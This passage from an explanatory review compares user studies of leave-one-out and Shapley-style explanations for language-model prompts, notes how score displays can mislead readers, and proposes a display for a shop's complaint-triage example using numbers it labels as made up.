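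Four other people, all with training in machine learning, compared these explanations with automatic ones. Each looked at ten sets of three explanations and chose the most helpful in each set. Averaged over the types of task, they chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. They chose the human-made explanation most often (75%) for questions that need several facts, where Boyle and colleagues think it helps to split a sentence into its separate claims.

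This is modest support for repairing an automatic split by hand, because it comes from only about 40 choices and the three explanations differed in how they calculated the scores as well as in their units. CafGa's scores are estimated Shapley values, so the study doesn't test whether LOO is easier to read.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues came closest to testing the choice between sentences and smaller units. They showed summaries of news articles to 88 machine learning practitioners and found no significant difference in preference between sentence scores and a mixture of sentence and phrase scores. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, and the user study didn't include LOO. Participants also thought scores based on BERTScore explained the summaries better than scores based on log-probability, a difference that hadn't appeared in the automatic tests.

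### Watching people use the tools

The user study of PromptExp is more relevant to LOO, because the tool masks one token at a time. Dong and colleagues gave ten software developers 20 minutes for three tasks, using explanations of a Llama 2 model:

| Task | Average rating out of 5 | Ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an explanation is reasonable and accurate | 4.2 | 42 of 50 |
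| Use an explanation to understand a wrong classification | 3.82 | 27 of 40 |
| Use an explanation to shorten a prompt | 4.2 | 16 of 20 |

These ratings are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. For the last task, it reports how helpful the developers found the tool, not whether the shortened prompts still worked.

The developers' comments may be more useful than the ratings. The explanation for a 33-word prompt was rated only 3.5, and one developer said that long prompts were hard to interpret because they had so many tokens. Another complained that the tool gave too much weight to words such as "positive" and "negative" in the instructions. Similarly, the format instruction in the shop's prompt gets the highest score. There was also a request to see the model's results for the altered prompts.

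*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a tool that splits sentences by their grammar, so that removing "neck" from "pain in the neck" also removes "in the". In a test, 97.2% of the altered sentences it produced contained no new grammatical errors. Users can merge or split the segments, replace them with other text, and browse a table of altered prompts with the share of answers that met a chosen condition.

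Eight people used the tool to study GPT-3.5's answer to a question that needs several facts. All of them began with the coloured attribution scores, and nearly all then filtered the table for the smallest change that altered the answer. One participant found that removing two apparently irrelevant segments made the model answer wrongly, an effect that scores for single segments could easily fail to show.

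Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the tool 4.62 out of 5 for exploring what would happen if the text changed, but only 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer. Two found the SHAP values hard to interpret. Participants often went back to the altered text to confirm a finding, and one called it "essential" to see which words were missing. The researchers recorded ratings and comments but didn't score how accurate participants' conclusions were.

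LOO meets that need more easily than Shapley values do. Each LOO score comes from one altered text, which a program can print next to the score. A Shapley value may summarise hundreds of altered texts, and no single one accounts for it.

*iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer trial, in which three engineers spent a month studying models that grade students' summaries. The tool masks single tokens or sentences and underlines each according to how the grade changes. One engineer found that removing a summary's first sentence could lower the grade by nearly 90%. All three considered this view of altered inputs the most useful feature for building trust. However, they had helped design the tool, and the one measured improvement in a model (r² rose from 0.79 to 0.82) came from a different feature, the display of attention weights.

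### Tests with right answers

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, did include LOO when testing whether people could predict a model's answers. Crowdworkers read film reviews or newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed what a small neural network had answered. Nguyen included many texts that the network got wrong, so that workers couldn't succeed just by judging the text themselves. The highlighted words came from LOO, LIME, gradients or a random choice.

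Workers' results correlated moderately with tests that delete the top-ranked words, so a ranking more faithful to the model probably helps people predict its answers, though Nguyen found that other factors also affected their judgements. In the deletion tests on film reviews, the network's answer changed after 6.4% of the words were deleted in LOO's order, 6.6% in LIME's order (with 5,000 altered inputs) and 68.4% in random order.

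The experiment can't show whether LOO scores are easier to understand, because the workers never saw any scores, and a highlighted word looks the same whichever method chose it. The simple meaning of a LOO score is an advantage only if the display explains it.

Explanations don't always improve people's work. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found that showing people SHAP values had no significant effect on their success at the task, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out SHAP halving the odds of success or multiplying them by 2.6.

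### Displays that mislead

Many tools rescale scores so that they add up to one. Suppose the shop's display shows three terms for the heater complaint and three for a complaint about a late parcel, with made-up numbers:

| Complaint | Term | Score | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | "smoke" | +0.470 | 73% |
| Heater | "burning smell" | +0.163 | 25% |
| Heater | "receipt" | +0.013 | 2% |
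| Parcel | "late" | +0.015 | 71% |
| Parcel | "parcel" | +0.005 | 24% |
| Parcel | "Tuesday" | +0.001 | 5% |

After rescaling, "late" looks as decisive as "smoke", although removing "late" barely changes the answer. A fixed scale for all complaints avoids this. Rescaling gets worse with negative scores, because they can bring the total close to zero. Scores of +0.50 and −0.40 add up to 0.10, so they turn into shares of 500% and −400%.

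Hiding the negative scores solves the arithmetic problem but removes information the shop needs. If the model labels a dangerous complaint "routine", the developer wants to know which details or rules counted against that label, and those have the negative scores. The tool by Coscia and colleagues lets users switch between absolute values, which hide the sign, and a red-to-blue scale, which preserves it.

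Colour also exaggerates the scores of long units. The shop's hazard rule has 14 words and a score of +0.598, while "smoke" has one word and a score of +0.470. If both are coloured in full, the rule's block of colour is more than 14 times as long, though its score is only slightly higher. Dividing the score by the number of words overcorrects, because the rule drops to 0.043 per word. A fixed-size mark in the margin represents both scores more fairly.

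*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports two studies of coloured text, with 64 crowdworkers in one and 36 in the other, and finds that the words around a coloured word, and their colours, can influence how people interpret it.

### A display for the heater complaint

The shop can avoid most of these problems by showing what the model read and how it answered, with the score in the last column. The display below keeps the prompt's sentences apart from the complaint's terms and doesn't rank them together. The numbers are made up.

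| Removed | What the model read instead | New answer | Probability of "urgent" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The full prompt and complaint | Urgent | 80% | |
| Prompt: the hazard rule | The prompt's other seven sentences | Routine | 44% | +0.598 |
| Prompt: the rule about products no longer in use | The prompt's other seven sentences | Urgent | 90% | −0.118 |
| Complaint: "smoke" | "The heater gives off" | Tie | 50% | +0.470 |
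| Complaint: "unplugged" | "I it at once" | Urgent | 86% | −0.072 |
| Complaint: "receipt" (control) | "I still have the" | Urgent | 79% | +0.013 |
| The hazard rule and "smoke" together | Both changes | Routine | 42% | +0.644 |

The altered text lets a reader judge the removal as well as the score. "I it at once" is clearly broken, so the developer should try a replacement for "unplugged" before relying on −0.072. The control gives an idea of how large a meaningless score can be, and the last row discourages people from adding overlapping scores.

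A long document needs a shorter display. The shop could show only the altered sentence and let the reader open the full text.

### What nobody has tested

No study appears to have tested directly whether readers understand term scores better than sentence scores, or whether the mixed split helps them. LOO did well in Delaunay's study on agreement with human-marked words, but such agreement shows that a ranking looks sensible to people, not that they can use it.

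A suitable experiment would give people the same complaints with different explanations and ask them to predict the model's answer after a stated change. If the change is always the removal of one unit, LOO has an unfair advantage, because its score already contains the result. The changes should also include removing several units, rewording a rule and adding a new fact. Another group could repair a faulty prompt, which would then be tested on complaints they haven't seen.

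The experiment would have to be larger than most of these studies. If readers predict correctly 60% of the time with one display and 75% with another, detecting the difference would take 152 independent answers per display, according to the formula for comparing flip rates. Several answers from the same person aren't independent, so ten participants answering 15 questions each wouldn't be enough.
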